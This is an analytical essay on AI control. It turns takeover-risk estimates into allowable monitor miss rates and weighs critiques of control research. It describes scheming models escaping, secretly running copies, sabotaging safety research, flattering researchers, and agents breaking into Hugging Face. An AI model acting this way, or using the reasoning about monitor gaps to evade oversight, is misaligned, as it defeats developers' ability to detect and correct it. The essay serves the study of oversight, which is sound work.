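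In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimates the risk of AI takeover under five levels of political will. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years of careful work on safety. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for this work. In Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months to work on safety, and in Plan D, a small team inside a company does so with limited computing power. Plan E involves almost no dedicated effort. His estimates range from 7% for Plan A to 75% for Plan E.

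These are also forecasts, each conditional on one of the plans, and they cover the whole transition to advanced AI. Greenblatt put the risk under Plan D, which is close to the present situation, at about 45%. In 2026, he raised his estimate for Plan A from 7% to about 19% and kept Plan D roughly the same. The Plan A figures are the risk he thinks would remain after a very serious effort, not targets, and even the lower one is far above a 2% limit.

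The next table compares these figures with the cautious standard that Shlegeris described in *Ten people on the inside*.

| Figure | Risk | Conditional on | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | A developer's models escape in their first year of use | Nothing further | Standard that Shlegeris doubts companies will meet |
| Below 5% | The same | A model trying fairly hard to get past the safety measures | Part of the same standard |
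| Below 2% | One deployment causes a catastrophe | The developer following its stated plan | Illustration |
| 10% or 20% a year | AI companies cause an AI takeover | No stated condition | Forecast |
| 7% to 75% | AI takeover over the whole transition | The level of political will | Forecast |

None of the figures is a catch rate, and to derive one from any of them, a developer has to make assumptions about how likely the model is to scheme and what it would do.

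### From a 2% limit to a miss rate

Let p be the probability that the model is scheming. To keep the total risk at or below 2%, the developer must keep the risk given scheming at or below 0.02/p.

Now assume that every missed attempt causes a catastrophe, that attempts are independent and that nothing changes between them. If the model makes n attempts, the highest miss rate the developer can allow is

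m = 1 − (1 − 0.02/p)^(1/n).

| Chance of scheming | Allowed risk from a schemer | Miss rate allowed, 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 8% | 8% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 100% | 2% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

The column for one attempt also applies to a developer that shuts the model down after the first catch.

The same 2% limit can therefore require a miss rate no higher than 40% or no higher than 0.02%. The first rate would fall short of the lowest level in IEC 61508, while the second would be at level 3. With a 25% chance of scheming, a monitor with a 1% miss rate stays within the limit for up to eight attempts. The total risk is 2.4% with ten attempts and 16% with 100.

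The amount of testing required varies as much as the target. In the middle row, the developer would need to catch about 36 staged attempts without a miss to show with 95% confidence that its monitor is good enough for one attempt. It would need about 360 for ten attempts and 3,600 for 100. These tests are all feasible if the staged attempts are independent and resemble what a real schemer would do.

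Doubts about that last condition lower the miss rate a developer can allow. In Redwood's example of a control test, a 4.5% chance that the red team had missed a decisive attack could explain most of the estimated risk. A developer with the same doubt and a 25% chance of scheming could allow a miss rate of only 3.7% for a single attempt, down from 8%. If it thought there was more than an 8% chance that the red team had missed such an attack, no measured miss rate would be low enough. It would have to improve the red team, find evidence that the model isn't scheming or give the model less access.

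A developer that accepted the 2% limit could use this calculation to see which assumption matters most. Cutting the number of possible attempts from 100 to one, perhaps by committing to shut the model down after a catch, raises the allowable miss rate by a factor of about 100, which few improvements to a monitor could match. Lowering the chance of scheming from 25% to 5% raises it by a factor of between five and six.

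### Risk from later and more careless AI

A developer could meet the 2% limit and leave most of the danger untouched if most of it comes from something other than scheming by the models it is testing. John Wentworth argues this in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). He starts with a simple picture in which AI becomes dangerous in two stages. Early transformative AI is roughly as capable as people and can greatly speed up research. Superintelligence comes later, and Wentworth expects it to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless somebody solves some hard technical problems first.

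Control researchers hope that the early AI can help solve those problems. Wentworth thinks the most likely failure is that it produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Researchers can't safely test a solution by building a superintelligence and seeing what happens, so they may not notice the error. The company would then believe it had solved the problem and build the more powerful system.

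This can happen without any scheming. The AI might flatter the researchers by finding clever arguments for their favourite ideas. If they ask it to criticise its own proposal, it might produce reassuring arguments with gaps that they can't see. The researchers might correctly establish that the AI isn't scheming and take this as a sign that its answers are right. A large company might also adopt a good solution in a simplified form that no longer works.

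Wentworth has heard many researchers put the chance of doom at 2% to 20% because they think early AI is that likely to scheme successfully. He finds this range sensible for that one danger but believes most of the total risk comes from other sources.

Suppose that early AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by scheming, and that later AI has an 80% chance of causing one if the early AI does not. The total risk is 82%, and perfect control of the early AI would lower it only to 80%. If the later risk were 20%, perfect control would lower the total from 28% to 20%. Control improves the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by the same proportion in both cases, about 11%, but someone who shares Wentworth's view would want to know whether the same effort could do more to reduce the 80%.

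In the comments on the post, Shlegeris calls it a reasonable account of the main limitations of control, but he is unconvinced that control should therefore get less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort. He thinks stopping early AI from escaping or massively sabotaging research is quite robustly good, but says he hasn't given a detailed justification for any numerical estimate of its importance. He also counts getting useful research out of a scheming model as part of control, although researchers have mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes.

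That second point matters for Wentworth's argument because it means control could also reduce the later risk. In the example, if control also stopped a schemer from spoiling alignment research, and this cut the later risk from 80% to 70%, the total risk would fall by 12 points instead of two. Catch rates for escapes and other sudden attacks would not measure this extra benefit, so a developer would have to measure how good the research was.

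Wentworth returned to the discussion about eight months later and wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their real disagreement but not debated it. He said he expects scheming in early AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, while Shlegeris expects the opposite.

Greenblatt has since described a danger of the kind that worries Wentworth. His *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) discusses misbehaviour that he doesn't attribute to coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage. He thinks the main cause is training that rewards the wrong behaviour on tasks whose results are hard to check, and that the problem would eventually be catastrophic if left unsolved. A model with this problem might produce bad safety research for years without ever attempting sabotage. Its developer could have a perfect catch rate and an excellent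 safety-usefulness frontier throughout, because both measures are based on the assumption that the danger comes from scheming.

### Whether control hides useful warnings

Jan Kulveit's *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025) makes a different objection, which he describes as mostly a guess about how things will play out. He argues that civilisation has many ways of resisting a takeover by any single agent. In most cases where control stops a misaligned AI, the rest of society would have stopped it anyway, but only after a moderately large incident that frightened people into taking the problem seriously. With control, the company quietly stops the AI and issues a vague statement that its safety systems worked as designed, so the world learns little until a more capable AI gets past the controls.

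In the comments, he compares control to a dam that holds back small floods but not the largest ones. People feel safe and build houses near the river, so a very large flood does more damage than it would have without the dam. He also points to aviation, where fatal accidents led governments to regulate problems people in the industry already knew about.

An invented example shows when this effect would outweigh the benefits of control. Suppose control reduces the chance of a frightening but limited incident from 40% to 10%, and the response to such an incident would lower the later risk of catastrophe from 50% to 40%. Control then raises the average later risk from 46% to 49%. It would still make a catastrophe less likely overall if it prevented an early catastrophe that otherwise had more than about a 5.6% chance of happening. The harm to later safety would disappear if companies published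 every attempt they stopped and people took the reports as seriously as real incidents.

Greenblatt replied that something like this is a real concern, but that he doubts it makes control harmful overall. He would be surprised if the best way to get enough evidence of misalignment were to avoid looking for it. He argues that Kulveit can be right only if there are incidents that control would prevent, that would provoke a strong response and that carry little risk of a takeover. The clearest example he can think of is a fairly weak AI that escapes and causes obvious damage but has almost no chance of taking over. He thinks this scenario is unlikely.

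Most of the strategies that worry Greenblatt would not cause a visible incident. If a model secretly runs copies of itself inside a company or sabotages the company's research, outsiders see nothing, so only the company can catch it. He thinks only an escape could provoke a much stronger response if the company caught it later, and even an escape might go unnoticed. He doesn't expect fatal accidents until it is too late for them to serve as a warning.

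Kulveit replied that it matters who catches the AI, because evidence that only a company's safety team sees may not lead to the regulation that public evidence might. He also expects incidents of every severity, from harmless oddities to disaster, and thinks hiding is harder for an AI than Greenblatt assumes.

OpenAI's incident of July 2026 is relevant to this disagreement, although nobody has shown that the models involved were scheming. If better monitoring had stopped the agents before they broke into Hugging Face, there would have been no outside victim and perhaps no public account. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own logs, much as Kulveit would predict. But Anthropic found incidents that nobody had noticed for months, which fits Greenblatt's view that harm often goes unnoticed unless a company looks for it.

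A catch rate is the same whether the company publishes its catches or keeps them secret, so it can't address Kulveit's concern on its own. The company could also report what share of its catches it had disclosed, and how soon.

### What developers would do after a catch

Many of the calculations above assume that a developer stops using a model once it catches the model misbehaving. In early 2024, Redwood Research thought it plausible that companies would adopt this policy, but acknowledged that readers might find it an absurdly weak request.

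Shlegeris has since become more doubtful. In Redwood Research's post on handling known schemers, he writes that companies won't necessarily stop even if they find strong evidence that their models are trying to escape. He thinks some might carry on even when this isn't justified. A company might instead look for the cause, train a new model without a very principled fix, and deploy it. He suggests that a reasonable observer might then put the chance that the new model is scheming at about 60%.

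The decision strongly affects whether a given monitor is good enough. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of scheming, and a schemer has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe before the first catch. If the developer stops at that point, the total risk is 1%, which is within the 2% limit. If the developer continues, the total is between 2% and 6%, based on Redwood's guess about the extra risk. The catch rate before the first catch is the same either way, so a safety case that cites it should also state what the developer will do after the first catch and give reasons to believe the developer will do it.

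Under the regulator that Shlegeris imagines, the developer could apply to use the model again, but it would have to meet the 2% limit with a known schemer. The risk it could allow if the model is scheming would drop from 8% to 2%, or to 3.3% for a retrained model with a 60% chance of scheming. A catch would therefore lead to a stricter standard just when the developer had a strong reason to get the model back into use.

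There is little direct evidence about how companies would behave. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company will sometimes hold back a valuable model, but OpenAI was responding to poor test results rather than to a catch. A company that had built its daily work around a model might find it much harder to give up.

Shlegeris also describes the minimum he thinks a reasonable company would do if it found that a model in use was scheming. It would tell the public and halt almost all use of every model at least as capable. It would resume only if independent experts without a conflict of interest believed that resuming was the best way for the company to reduce risk. He doesn't expect companies to be that responsible.

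Nuclear safeguards separate detecting a problem from deciding what to do about it. According to the IAEA, its Director General reports a suspected violation to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds a case to answer, it informs the member states and the United Nations, and governments then decide how to respond. The same procedure applies if inspectors cannot verify that no diversion has taken place. An AI company under a similar rule would have to report serious gaps in its monitoring as well as any misbehavior it catches. OpenAI, for example, would have had to report that about 10% of its Codex traffic might have gone unreviewed for two months, even if there was no sign that a model had exploited the gap.
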